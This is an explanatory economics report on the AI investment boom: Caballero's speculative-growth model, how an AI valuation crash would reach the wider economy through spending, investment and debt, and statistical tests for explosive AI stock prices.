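| Interest rate | rises | ends up lower than before the boom | returns to its old level |
| Wages | rise, then stay flat during AI deployment | end up higher | fall back to their old level, but not below it |
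| Owners | earn less than they expected and consume less | own more capital and eventually consume more | have paid for capital that they then let wear out |

Prices fall after both successful and failed booms, but to different levels. After a successful boom, rational investors are willing to pay a price that leads to the high state, so *q* can adjust as the belief fades. After a failed boom, the only rational price leads back to the low state. If AI deployment has already begun, *q* has slipped back to $\bar q$ by the time the belief becomes too weak, and then suddenly drops below it. Firms then replace only some of the capital that wears out, so the economy gradually loses the extra capital, including data centres.

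The interest rate during the boom equals the true return on capital plus the belief wedge. If the interest rate is 5% and the wedge is 4%, capital actually earns 1%. Interest rates are therefore high while firms are building and fall only once the economy is rich in capital. A low interest rate during the boom would not fit this account, although Caballero interprets falls in long-term bond yields around major AI releases as news about the eventual high-capital state.

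Wages depend on how much conventional capital there is for each unit of effective labour. This ratio rises before AI deployment, stays constant during it because firms add both kinds of capital together, and rises again afterwards. Workers' share of output falls because AI does more of the work and the earnings from it go to its owners. In the example, wages end up 3.5% higher and output 11% higher.

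Owners fund the investment by consuming less, but the extra return that persuaded them to invest never arrives. They consume about 12% more in the high state than in the low state, but that may not make up for the consumption they gave up to get there. Caballero showed in the June 2026 version that if the initial optimism is strong enough, owners lose overall, because they consume almost nothing at the start.

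A constant wedge just above 0.29% would eventually take the example economy to the threshold. If the belief fades over time, the wedge has to start higher to get there, which raises prices more and cuts owners' consumption more sharply.

### From rational optimism to mistaken beliefs

Caballero, Emmanuel Farhi and Mohamad Hammour published the original model of speculative growth in 2006, with the American boom of the 1990s in mind. In the model, high share prices encourage investment, and the resulting growth makes more funds available for investment, which helps to justify the prices. The economy can move from the low state to the high one with investors behaving rationally.

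The AI paper began as an application of that model. In the first public version, from December 2025, Caballero asked whether AI valuations were a bubble and answered "both yes and no". The January 2026 version explains that both the boom and the crash can be self-fulfilling. If investors all expect the high state, prices jump, firms invest, and the economy gets there, so the high prices are rational. But if investors lose confidence halfway, prices and investment fall and the economy returns to the low state, even if nothing else has changed.

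That version also needed firms to respond to share prices neither too weakly nor too strongly. Caballero called it "a possibility argument" and did not claim that actual AI valuations were fully rational. The May version kept the same approach.

In June Caballero dropped the rational path, so the economy could reach the high state only if investors were too optimistic. He called their beliefs extrapolative because they priced capital as if their current estimate of the extra return would last for ever. But they already revised that estimate by Bayes' rule, so the move to "Bayesian learning" in July is smaller than it sounds. The July version adds the formula for the required wedge and the proof that learning can be too fast. In the latest abstract on the website of the National Bureau of Economic Research, which issues the paper, Caballero likewise writes that the outcome depends on both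 the size and the duration of the optimism.

The change between the May and June versions matters much more. In the earlier versions, investors were right about their returns if the boom succeeded, but in the later ones they are wrong even then. The treatment of consumption changed at the same time. In the January version, owners' consumption followed a fixed rule based on their wealth, including paper gains. Since June, owners have consumed whatever is left after investment, so a rise in share prices gives them nothing extra to spend. This makes a boom harder to finance, which probably explains much of the change in the result.

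The size of the legacy changed as well. Comparing the high state with the low state in each version's own example gives:

| | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in capital | 253% | 33% |
| Increase in output | 72% | 11% |
| Increase in wages | 18% | 3.5% |
| Workers' share of output | from 67% to 46% | from 67% to 62% |
| Interest rate | from 1.4% to 0.5% | from 3.0% to 2.6% |

Caballero says the July figures are illustrative, not chosen to match real data, and the table gives good reason to treat them that way. The model can explain how a legacy might arise, but it can't predict how large a legacy the AI boom would leave.

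### How well the argument fits AI

Overvaluation is useful in this model only if AI's productivity falls within a certain range. In the July example, a unit of AI capital adds 0.42 to effective labour. If it added more than about 0.435, the low state would disappear, and rational investors would reach the high state without overvaluing AI. If it added less than about 0.40, the high state would disappear, and no boom could leave lasting capital. A higher limit on AI capital would lower the bottom of this range. Anyone confident that AI will be enormously productive has little need for Caballero's defence of high valuations, because ordinary investment would be enough to reach the high state.

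The short life of AI chips is a more serious problem. Caballero noted in May that faster obsolescence or more expensive funding could eliminate the high state. In the July example, all capital loses 5% of its value a year, and raising this to 5.2% is enough to remove the high state, as is raising the return that owners require by 0.2 percentage points. Allowing firms to use more AI would restore the high state, but only if depreciation stayed below about 7.4%.

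Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment depreciates by 25% a year. AI capital makes up about 11% of all capital in the example's high state. If it depreciated by 25% a year and everything else by 5%, the average rate would be about 7.2%. This comparison is rough, because the model has a single depreciation rate and firms would install less AI if it wore out faster. But it suggests that chips are unlikely to be the kind of capital that sustains itself after a boom.

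Earlier booms left more durable capital behind. *The AI Bubble's Shaky Math* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) notes that the fibre laid in the dot-com years still works. In the May version, Caballero cites Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that planned American data-centre projects could cost $8.2 trillion from 2026 to 2032, or about 2.8% of GDP a year. Comparable spending averaged 2.4% for railways and 0.8% for telecommunications and fibre. But the AI figure includes computing equipment, much of which firms will have to replace within a few years. Buildings and power supply will last longer. Know-how could outlast all of it, as in Hirano and colleagues' model, though Caballero's model doesn't include accumulated knowledge.

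The model is also a weak guide to how overvalued AI shares could become. In the July example, a 7% rise in the price of capital would leave its owners nothing to consume. Yet AI-related companies have gained about $19 trillion in value on the stock market since ChatGPT came out, according to an estimate attributed to Goldman Sachs that Caballero also cites in May. Real companies can borrow and raise money abroad, so their current owners don't have to cut their own spending to fund investment. Much of these companies' market value also reflects expected profits from software, brands and market power, which the model leaves out because its shares are claims on capital.

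Workers are safe in the model partly because it assumes that everyone who wants a job has one, workers own no shares, and nobody has debts. Under these assumptions, workers can't lose their jobs or savings in a crash. The result about wages is therefore not evidence that workers would come through a real crash unharmed.

How quickly investors learn may also depend on the boom. In the model, they get evidence at the same rate however much AI capital firms have installed. In practice, a large build-out would quickly show whether customers will pay for the extra computing. Faster investment would then bring the economy closer to the threshold, but investors would also learn the truth sooner.

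A fall in AI share prices would not show whether Caballero is right, because his model predicts one whether the boom succeeds or fails. Investment after the fall would be more informative. If firms kept replacing their chips and data centres at normal prices, that would fit a successful boom, while letting their total stock shrink would fit a failed one. Spending could also fall sharply after a successful boom, because firms that have finished catching up, as in Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, need only maintain what they have built.

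## How a fall in AI valuations would reach the wider economy

Caballero's model leaves out job losses and debts. In a real economy, a fall in AI shares would also affect people who own none of them. Shareholders would spend less, firms would buy less equipment, and lenders would lose money and might then lend less to everyone else.

### Less spending by households

People who lose wealth usually cut their yearly spending by a small fraction of the loss, which economists call the wealth effect. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated it in 2021 by comparing American counties where residents own a lot of shares with counties where they own few. When share prices rose, local businesses such as shops and restaurants hired more people in the counties where residents owned more. From the difference, they inferred that households spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra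 dollar of stock wealth. At that rate, a retired couple whose shares fall from $500,000 to $350,000 would spend about $4,800 less a year.

A $10 trillion loss for American households would equal about half of what AI-related companies have gained in market value since the release of ChatGPT. If households cut their annual spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $320 billion less a year, or 1% of American GDP. The table shows the results for other losses and spending responses.

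| Loss of stock wealth | 2 cents per dollar | 3.2 cents per dollar | 5 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | $100 billion (0.3% of GDP) | $160 billion (0.5%) | $250 billion (0.8%) |
| $10 trillion | $200 billion (0.6%) | $320 billion (1.0%) | $500 billion (1.6%) |
| $20 trillion | $400 billion (1.3%) | $640 billion (2.0%) | $1,000 billion (3.1%) |

GDP would fall by less than this at first, because some of the missing purchases would have been imports. But a restaurant that loses customers may lay off a waiter, who then spends less. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimated that a 20% rise in share prices increases total hours worked by at least 0.7% after two years if the central bank does nothing to offset it. A 20% fall should have roughly the opposite effect.

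A fall in AI shares could reduce consumer spending by less than usual, because shareholders who never trusted the gains had no reason to spend more during the boom and so have no extra spending to cut. It could also reduce spending by more than usual if the crash makes people worry about their jobs.

Some of the losses would fall on foreigners. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warned that investors hold so many AI assets across borders that "the losses could spread around the world".

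### Less investment by firms

In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, yearly investment by the five big spenders drops by about $650 billion, or 2% of American GDP, from its 2027 level. American production would drop by less, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP is total spending minus imports, so cancelling an order for an imported server lowers investment and imports by the same amount and leaves GDP unchanged.

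In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the Columbia finance professor Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) breaks down the cost of a typical 200-megawatt data-centre campus. The building costs about $2.2 billion, the power supply $0.4 billion, and the chips and other computing equipment $5.6 billion. The building and power supply, about a third of the $8.2 billion total, are clearly domestic spending because local workers and firms do most of the construction. The domestic share of the equipment is less certain, since even a chip made in Taiwan may earn a large profit for its American designer. The table uses three values for that share and treats the building and power supply as entirely domestic.

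| Domestic share of equipment | Domestic share of the whole campus | American production lost if investment falls by $650 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | $206 billion (0.6% of GDP) |
| 25% | 49% | $317 billion (1.0%) |
| 50% | 66% | $428 billion (1.3%) |

The companies also build abroad, which would lower all three figures. Imports also affect estimates of the boom's benefits. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, calculate that data centres and chip factories have added 0.4 percentage points a year to American growth since 2022. They warn that this may be too high because some of the equipment is imported.

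AI investment can stop contributing to growth without falling. The expected increase from about $800 billion in 2026 to $1,090 billion in 2027 would add roughly 0.9% of GDP to spending, before subtracting imports. If investment then stayed at $1,090 billion, it would add nothing to growth in 2028.

Past investment booms give a rough idea of how much the economy might slow. Aldasoro and colleagues found that when booms in mining, oil, commercial property and technology ended, GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average. The slowdown was largest after the dot-com boom, although that boom was small relative to GDP. But their measure compares growth after a boom with growth during it, and the American economy grew so fast in the late 1990s that it could slow a great deal and still have only a mild recession in 2001.

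They also considered the AI boom modest by historical standards, at about 1% of GDP. That figure covers US data centres and chip factories up to mid-2025, and spending has risen steeply since. By October 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh expected American data centres and related infrastructure to cost more than $10 trillion over seven years, or 3.6% of GDP a year, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese news report on the IMF's annual meeting.

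Imports protect American GDP by shifting the loss to other countries. South Korea looks exposed, since its exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, according to the same report. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the United States and China account for over three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI-related equipment. Asian suppliers would therefore struggle to find other customers.

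### How companies pay for data centres

The big technology companies used to pay for most of their investment with cash from their businesses, but AI has become too expensive for that. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that meeting the companies' extra computing needs would cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with more than half coming from outside investors. About 60% of the total would be equity, including the companies' own money, and 40% would be debt. The debt would consist of about $800 billion of private credit, $200 billion of corporate debt and $150 billion of structured finance, in which a financier packages claims on many payments and sells them to investors.

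One year of corporate bond sales has already overtaken the corporate debt that Morgan Stanley expected over four years. The large technology companies sold just over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). In November 2026, the Bank of England estimated that their AI-related bonds would exceed $305 billion for the year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026) reported that the Bank had counted about $450 billion of AI debt by the start of October, including debt from other borrowers such as chip makers and data-centre operators.

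Companies can also rent data centres. A lease commits them to years of payments, much as a loan does, but some of those payments may not be counted among their debts. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the big technology companies have committed to $970 billion in lease payments, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets.

Private credit is lending by investment funds instead of banks. Aldasoro and colleagues found that these funds had lent over $200 billion to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing, and expected the total to reach $300–600 billion by 2030. Morgan Stanley's forecast is much higher, at $800 billion by 2028, though the two may define AI lending differently. AI-related loans make up almost 8% of all private credit but only about 5% of the average fund's lending, because a minority of funds make most of these loans.

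A special-purpose vehicle is a company that exists to own one project and borrow against it. Meta used one for Hyperion, a data centre with a planned capacity of two gigawatts. It sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion against a project worth $30 billion. The debt runs until 2049, but Meta has agreed to rent the site for five four-year periods from 2029 and can leave at the end of each. If it leaves, the site is put up for sale, and Meta must cover any shortfall below a guaranteed price.

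Beignet pays 6.58% interest. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta would have paid at least one percentage point less on ordinary bonds. The extra interest adds up to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. In return, Meta avoids reporting the debt as its own. American accounting rules let it leave both the future rent and the guarantee out of its reported debt, although it is certain to owe one or the other. The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing".

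### Why debt makes a crash worse

Suppose a data centre worth $100 million loses 30% of its value, and nobody has guaranteed its debt. Lenders have the first claim on what is left, so how much of the loss they bear depends on how much the owners borrowed.

| Debt | Owners lose | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | – |
| $25 million | $30 million | nothing |
| $75 million | $25 million | $5 million |
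| $90 million | $10 million | $20 million |

At the end of 2025, Meta's own debt was 25% of its capital at book value, while Beignet borrowed 90% of the value of its project. Van Nieuwerburgh puts typical borrowing at 70–80% for data-centre buildings and their power supply.

A fall in a company's share price makes its shareholders poorer, but the company doesn't have to repay their losses. If it has borrowed to build a data centre, it has to keep paying interest whatever the data centre earns. If it can't, it may have to sell the data centre when other owners are selling too, which lowers the price for all of them.

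The damage spreads further if the lender has also borrowed. Suppose a lender has $100 of loans, funded by $10 of its own money and $90 from others. If it loses $4, it has $6 of its own money left. To get back to $10 of its own money for every $100 of loans, it has to shrink its lending to $60. Most of the borrowers who lose credit may have nothing to do with AI.

Who bears the losses, and how much they have borrowed, helps explain why some crashes hurt the economy more than others. Shareholders bore much of the loss when internet companies failed after 2000, although some telecommunications companies also defaulted on large debts. In 2008 the losses on American mortgages fell on banks that had borrowed heavily, and a deep recession followed.

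AI lending still differs from mortgage lending before 2008. Private credit funds mostly lock in their investors' money for four to eight years, so they face less risk of sudden withdrawals than banks. But banks provide credit lines to special-purpose vehicles, and insurers hold AI debt. The BIS warns that trouble could spread when a vehicle has to refinance its debt or when lenders call on a guarantee. Hyperion's lenders depend on Meta's guarantee, which would be worth least if an AI crash badly weakened Meta.

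Aldasoro and colleagues see a conflict between AI companies' share prices and their borrowing costs. Private credit funds charge AI companies about 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, almost the same as they charge other borrowers, which suggests that AI loans are about as risky as any others. Yet share prices imply extraordinary profits. They conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits. But both prices could be right, because a lender gets the same interest whether a company does fairly well or spectacularly well.

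### Short-lived chips and circular deals

Chips are poor security for a long loan because they lose value quickly. If they depreciate by 25% a year, $100 of chips is worth $56 after two years. An owner who borrowed $70 against them would have to repay at least $14 by then for the chips to still cover the debt. After 4.7 years, the average length of an AI loan in Aldasoro and colleagues' data, the chips would be worth about $26.

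So far, technology companies have paid for much of their computing equipment with their own money, while outside lenders have funded buildings and power. Most of the debt therefore funds assets that last longer than the equipment. But a building can become outdated if new chips need more power or cooling than it can provide. Van Nieuwerburgh also points out that a technology company with too much capacity might keep using its own buildings and leave the leased ones, so outside investors could take losses first.

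How quickly equipment wears out affects the depth and length of a slump, as well as the risk of default. If firms own 40% more equipment than they need and stop buying, depreciation of 25% a year would remove the surplus in about 14 months, while 5% a year would take more than six years. But firms with short-lived equipment normally spend much more each year on replacement, so their suppliers lose more orders when they stop buying. A crash would therefore hit chip makers very hard. It might not last long, though, because the rapid depreciation that weakens Caballero's case for lasting capital would also clear the surplus sooner.

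Companies that invest in their own customers add another risk. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which promises to buy $40 billion of computing from it. The cloud company borrows $20 billion to build the data centre. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses its stake as well as the promised sales, which it would lose if any customer failed, and the data centre it borrowed to build stands partly empty.

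Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, examined 14 circular AI deals since 2023 for the IMF. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, reports that Wu called the combined effect on revenue, investments and debt a "triple whammy". The money put into these deals equals about two thirds of the promised revenue, so the commitments are weak evidence of what customers would buy without that funding. The European Central Bank also warns, in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to judge.

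A circular deal can still work out well if the developer's own customers pay enough for its products that it can honour its commitments. In that case, the early investment simply helped it get started.

### Official estimates of a crash

The IMF has published the most specific estimates. The table compares its newest scenarios, from the *World Economic Outlook* (2026) published in October, with an earlier estimate from its *global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) and the BIS economists' evidence on past booms. The output losses in the newest scenario come from a Chinese financial news report, 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026).

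| Estimate | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | AI shares fall moderately and credit gets tighter | World growth falls by 0.4% relative to the forecast |
| IMF scenario, October 2026 | Disappointed investors cause a sharp fall in asset prices and AI investment | By 2028, GDP is 1.1% lower worldwide and 1.8% lower in the United States |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, January 2026 | An investment boom ends, as in past cases | GDP growth is over one percentage point lower on average |

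In the IMF's October 2026 scenario, households lose wealth and consume less, trade weakens, including Asian exports, and the dollar loses value. The IMF stresses that this is not a forecast and gives no odds for it. It also considers two other scenarios. In one, AI raises productivity while inflation stays under control. In the other, AI succeeds but shortages of chips and other supplies push up inflation and interest rates for a while.

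In the crash scenario, world growth in 2028 would also be up to 1.3 percentage points lower, according to 凤凰网, but this figure is harder to interpret. If growth is 1.3 points lower in that year alone and GDP ends the year 1.1% below the forecast, GDP must have been slightly above the forecast in 2027. That would make sense if the boom continued for another year before the crash. Neither news report gives the assumed fall in share prices, so we can't scale the losses to a larger or smaller crash.

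The IMF's 1.8% for the United States is close to the total of about 2% from the simple estimates above. A $10 trillion loss of stock wealth reduces spending by about 1% of GDP, and a $650 billion fall in investment reduces production by about another 1% if a quarter of the equipment is domestic. The agreement is partly luck, because the sizes of both shocks are assumed and the simple estimates leave out losses to lenders and any response from the central bank.

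A 1.8% loss would be serious, but the economy could still grow over the full year. The IMF expects American growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. If growth would otherwise have been 2.3% and the whole loss came in one year, the economy would still grow by about 0.5% that year, though it could shrink for a few months.

### What central banks and governments could do

A central bank would normally respond by cutting interest rates, but this would do little directly for AI equipment. On Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, a chip has to earn 40% of its price each year, and it would still have to earn 38% if the required return fell by two percentage points. For a house with a required return of 6% and depreciation of 2%, the same cut would lower the yearly cost by a quarter, from 8% of the price to 6%. Lower rates would therefore revive home building much sooner than data centre construction,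 and home building could replace some of the lost jobs.

High inflation could delay cuts to interest rates. The IMF expects prices worldwide to rise by 4.7% in 2026, largely because war in the Middle East has made oil expensive. But an AI crash would itself reduce inflation by lowering demand. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* suggests that AI investment may be pushing up interest rates by increasing the demand for capital, and a crash would remove that pressure.

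Central banks can also lend to sound banks that are short of cash, or buy bonds when no one else will, so that borrowers don't all have to sell at once. This would protect the supply of credit without rescuing shareholders of AI companies. It works less well for private credit funds and special-purpose vehicles, because central banks usually lend to banks and complicated contracts make it hard to see who will bear the losses.

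Governments could spend more or cut taxes. Replacing lost demand worth 2% of American GDP would take about $640 billion of extra government spending a year. Many governments already have large debts, and government bond yields in several rich countries are near their highest in two decades. The Bank of England warns that rising public debt leaves governments less able to respond to shocks.

The IMF therefore recommends that regulators prepare in advance by limiting borrowing in AI and private credit, according to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, a report by 耿 and 刘 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. It also wants them to limit liquidity mismatches, in which a fund owns assets that are slow to sell but has promised investors quick access to their money. Van Nieuwerburgh suggests disclosing leases and guarantees more clearly, so that investors and regulators can see where risk is building up.

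### A mild recession or a severe one

The companies that have borrowed the most for AI in absolute terms are also among the world's richest. The chief credit officer of Moody's, quoted by 凤凰网, says they entered this investment cycle with plenty of cash. They could write off a lot of equipment without defaulting, and shareholders would bear most of the loss. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to the economy and the financial system to be moderate. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh thought it was too early to call AI a systemic risk like past credit booms. The swings in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 caused only limited trouble in other markets, according to the Bank of England.

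The January and March assessments came before most of the year's borrowing, and the Bank was more worried in its November report. It said the links between AI companies and their lenders had made it increasingly likely that stress in one place would spread to others. The weak points are probably the AI developers, which have promised to buy far more computing than they can pay for out of current profits, and the specialised data-centre firms that depend on them. Bonds of one such firm, CoreWeave, fell in October.

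Investors who put money into data centres to reduce their risk may also be disappointed. Van Nieuwerburgh found that the beta of listed American data-centre property companies had risen from about 0.5 to 1, so their shares now move about as much as the whole stock market. They have also become as sensitive to the share prices of companies outside AI as to those of AI companies. In a crash, they would probably fall with the rest of the market.

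On this evidence, a sharp slowdown or a mild recession looks more likely than a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, mainly because the biggest borrowers can absorb large losses. That could change if borrowing keeps growing at its 2026 pace or if a crash coincides with a jump in government bond yields. Higher yields would lower share prices further and make refinancing more expensive when governments would need to borrow to support the economy.

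## Statistical tests for explosive AI stock prices

Since 2025, several teams of econometricians have tested AI shares for explosive prices, the accelerating rises that a rational bubble would produce. They disagree about which shares have had them, and explosive prices are weaker evidence of a bubble than the term suggests.

### Regressing a price on its own past value

The tests start from a regression that predicts a price *y* from its previous value:

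$$y_t = \mu + \delta\, y_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here *μ* is a constant and *u* is unpredictable news. The coefficient *δ* determines how long the effect of news lasts. Suppose good news adds $10 to a price that a researcher records once a month:

| Coefficient *δ* | Effect left after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $5.40 | $1.58 |
| 1 | $10 | $10 |
| 1.02 | $12.68 | $20.40 |

If the coefficient on the previous period's price is below one, the price drifts back to its usual level after a $10 gain. If the coefficient is exactly one, the price follows a random walk, so the $10 gain stays in the price but does not help predict the next change. If it is above one, the price is explosive because each gain leads to further gains.

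Subtracting the previous price from both sides gives the version that researchers estimate:

$$\Delta y_t = \mu + (\delta-1)\,y_{t-1} + \sum_{k}\phi_k\,\Delta y_{t-k} + u_t$$

The added terms allow for short-run momentum. Dividing the estimate of *δ* − 1 by its standard error gives the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) statistic, and a high value suggests explosive growth. The usual tables for such statistics don't apply to random walks, so researchers simulate thousands of them to see how high the statistic gets by chance.

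The tests can give different results for a share's price and for its logarithm. If a share rises by 10% a year, its price is explosive, but the logarithm of its price climbs in a straight line. A test on logarithms therefore detects only growth that speeds up in percentage terms. The earlier $60 share with the $10 bubble meets this stricter standard, because its price rises by 1.3% in the first year and 5.2% in the thirtieth.

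### How the procedures date a bubble

In 2011 Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu published an expanding-window test. The researcher runs the regression on an early stretch of data, then reruns it as each later observation is added, until the sample ends. The bubble's estimated start is the first date on which the statistic exceeds its critical value, and its estimated end is the first date on which the statistic falls back below that value, after a minimum duration that rules out very brief episodes.

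Every window in this test begins on the same day, so an early boom and crash remain in all the later regressions and can hide a second boom. Phillips, Shuping Shi and Yu therefore introduced a flexible-window test in 2015, usually called PSY, which also varies the starting date:

$$\text{BSADF}_t = \max_{s\,\le\,t-w}\ \text{ADF}_{s,t}$$

ADF<sub>*s,t*</sub> is the statistic for the window from *s* to *t*, and *w* is the shortest window allowed. Researchers date episodes by comparing BSADF with its critical value at each date. They use the highest BSADF to decide whether the sample contains any episode.

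*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the logarithm of the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq index from 1975 to 2025. With 611 months of data and a minimum window of 50 months, the test searches 158,203 windows, compared with 562 in the expanding-window test. A random walk is bound to look explosive in some of that many windows, so the critical value has to be high.

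Even the dot-com boom barely passes the test for explosive prices. In data ending in 2005, the highest statistic is 2.199, just above the 5% critical value of 2.175, which a random walk would exceed in 5% of samples. Adding twenty more years of data leaves the highest statistic unchanged but raises the critical value to 2.239, so the boom is no longer significant at the 5% level.

The estimated dates are just as sensitive. In the shorter sample, Chen and colleagues find explosive growth in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000. The expanding-window test gives a single episode from June 1995 to September 2000.

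### Correcting for changing volatility

Both procedures were designed for prices with roughly constant volatility. AI shares alternate between calm and turbulent periods, and a chance run of large daily gains can look like explosive growth. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) adapts the expanding-window test to changing volatility and applies it to the daily share prices of twelve firms: Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, Nvidia, Broadcom, Palantir, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the memory-chip maker Micron.

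Their statistic is *n*(*δ̂* − 1), where *n* is the number of days so far and *δ̂* is the estimated coefficient. To set the thresholds that make the correction, they simulated random walks with persistent swings in volatility. They found that the statistic's 90th percentile is close to log(*n*)/10, which they use as the threshold for the start of a bubble. With 1,000 days of data, about four years, this threshold is 0.69, which corresponds to an estimated daily coefficient of 1.0007.

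Sarkar and Wells use a different threshold for the end of a bubble, because by then the price has been through an explosive phase and a random walk is no longer the right comparison. They simulated many bubbles of different lengths and strengths and chose log(*n*)/2, which is 3.45 after *n* = 1,000 days. They also require the statistic to stay above the starting threshold for two months and below the ending threshold for one month.

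The ending threshold of 3.45 is five times the starting one because a strong bubble pushes the statistic far above both, and a fall to 3.45 then already suggests that the explosive phase is over. But in a mild episode the statistic may never reach 3.45, in which case the condition for an end is met from the first day.

The method also assumes that average volatility approaches a constant level as the sample gets longer. This assumption would fail if a share became permanently more volatile halfway through the sample, as might happen to a firm that AI has transformed.

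Sarkar and Wells date these main episodes:

| Company | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 | March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 | September 2024 |
| TSMC | September 2025 | still going when the data end in 2026 |
| Alphabet | October 2025 | still going |
| Micron | October 2025 | still going |

In one of their charts, Nvidia's episode instead runs from January to August 2024. They found only brief episodes at Meta, Broadcom, Palantir and ASML, no sustained episode at Microsoft, Apple or Amazon, and none in the Nasdaq index from 2020 to 2026.

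The end date in these tests marks the point at which growth stopped accelerating, so a "collapse" need not involve a crash. Nvidia's shares reached $147 in November 2024, two months after the supposed collapse, up from about $18 in January 2023.

They defend the dates of Nvidia's explosive episode by pointing out that it began after a surprisingly good earnings report in November 2023 and ended after the August 2024 report, when analysts were raising their forecasts more slowly. This is good evidence that the dates are meaningful but poor evidence of a bubble, because a share's fundamental value would also rise when profits beat expectations.

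The statistical evidence is also weaker than the dates suggest. Sarkar and Wells calculated 95% confidence intervals for each firm's coefficient over 2022–2026, and only Micron's lies entirely above one. For most of the other firms, the data are compatible with a random walk.

### Conflicting verdicts on the same shares

With the standard expanding-window test, Sarkar and Wells found explosive prices at 11 of the 12 firms in 2022–2026, and at 10 of the 11 they could test in 2018–2020. With their own thresholds, they found explosive prices at six firms in the later period and only at Tesla in the earlier one. They consider it implausible that nearly every firm had a bubble in both periods. That judgement about the results is reasonable, but it does not test the method.

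Their simulations provide better support. When they put a bubble into artificial data with constant volatility, their method identified its start about 82% of the time and the standard test about 74%. Both tests did worse when volatility changed strongly, at 66% and 62%, and the method's advantage was smallest there, even though they designed it partly for such data.

Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, used the flexible-window test on the "Magnificent Seven", the seven largest American technology firms. They allowed for movements in the market and in each firm's industry, and found bubbles in all seven stocks and in the Nasdaq between January 2017 and January 2025. The table compares their results for the AI boom with the others. Chen and colleagues' results for individual firms also cover earlier years, including Tesla's long episode in 2020–2021.

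| | Basele and colleagues, December 2022 to January 2025 | Sarkar and Wells, 2022–2026 | Chen and colleagues, prices alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | explosive | explosive | explosive |
| Alphabet | explosive | explosive | explosive |
| Microsoft | explosive | no | explosive |
| Tesla | explosive | no | explosive |
| Amazon | explosive | no | no |
| Meta | explosive | no | no |
| Apple | no | no | no |
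| Nasdaq index | explosive | no | none during the AI boom |

The two studies agree on Alphabet partly because Basele and colleagues' data end nine months before the start of the episode that Sarkar and Wells found. Nvidia is the only company for which both studies clearly found explosive prices in the same period.

Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the tests. Sarkar and Wells allow one bubble per share and start every window on the same date, while the flexible-window test can detect a short burst anywhere in the sample. Basele and colleagues also found that most of the coefficients were extremely close to one, so a different threshold or starting date can easily change the result. Only Nvidia and Tesla, in 2017–2021, were far enough above one to count as "mildly explosive". A follow-up paper, *From Innovation to Speculation* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2026), still reports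 clear signs of exuberance in most of the seven stocks, concentrated in a few such as Nvidia, and warns that index funds are less diversified than their owners assume.

BIS's *Bubble conditions in US equities and gold?* (2025) reports that a flexible-window test found explosive price growth in both the S&P 500 and gold in late 2025, the first time in at least 50 years that it had found this in both at once. Because gold has little to do with AI profits, its simultaneous rise suggests that something besides AI, such as the money small investors were putting into both, may have pushed up share prices too.

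### Explosive prices without a bubble

Profits from a new technology can make a share's fundamental value explosive. The share in the earlier example pays $4 a year, has a fundamental value of $50 and sells for $60. A second share also pays $4 a year but will make one extra payment of $100.63 in year 30. At a discount rate of 8%, that payment is worth $10 today, so the second share's fundamental value is $60. As the payment gets closer, its present value grows by 8% a year, the same rate as the $10 bubble. The two shares have identical prices and dividends until year 30, so no test on those data could show which one contains the bubble.

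AI investors who expect large profits in the distant future believe they own the share with the extra payment.

Chen and colleagues measured how often this kind of problem causes the flexible-window test to signal a bubble falsely. They simulated an economy without bubbles in which a new technology temporarily speeds up dividend growth, and investors price this in. At the 5% level, the test should have signalled a bubble in 5% of samples. It did so in 93% with log prices, after removing a steady trend, and in 100% with the price-dividend ratio. Without the technology, that ratio would have been constant in their model, so even a modest technology boom stands out.

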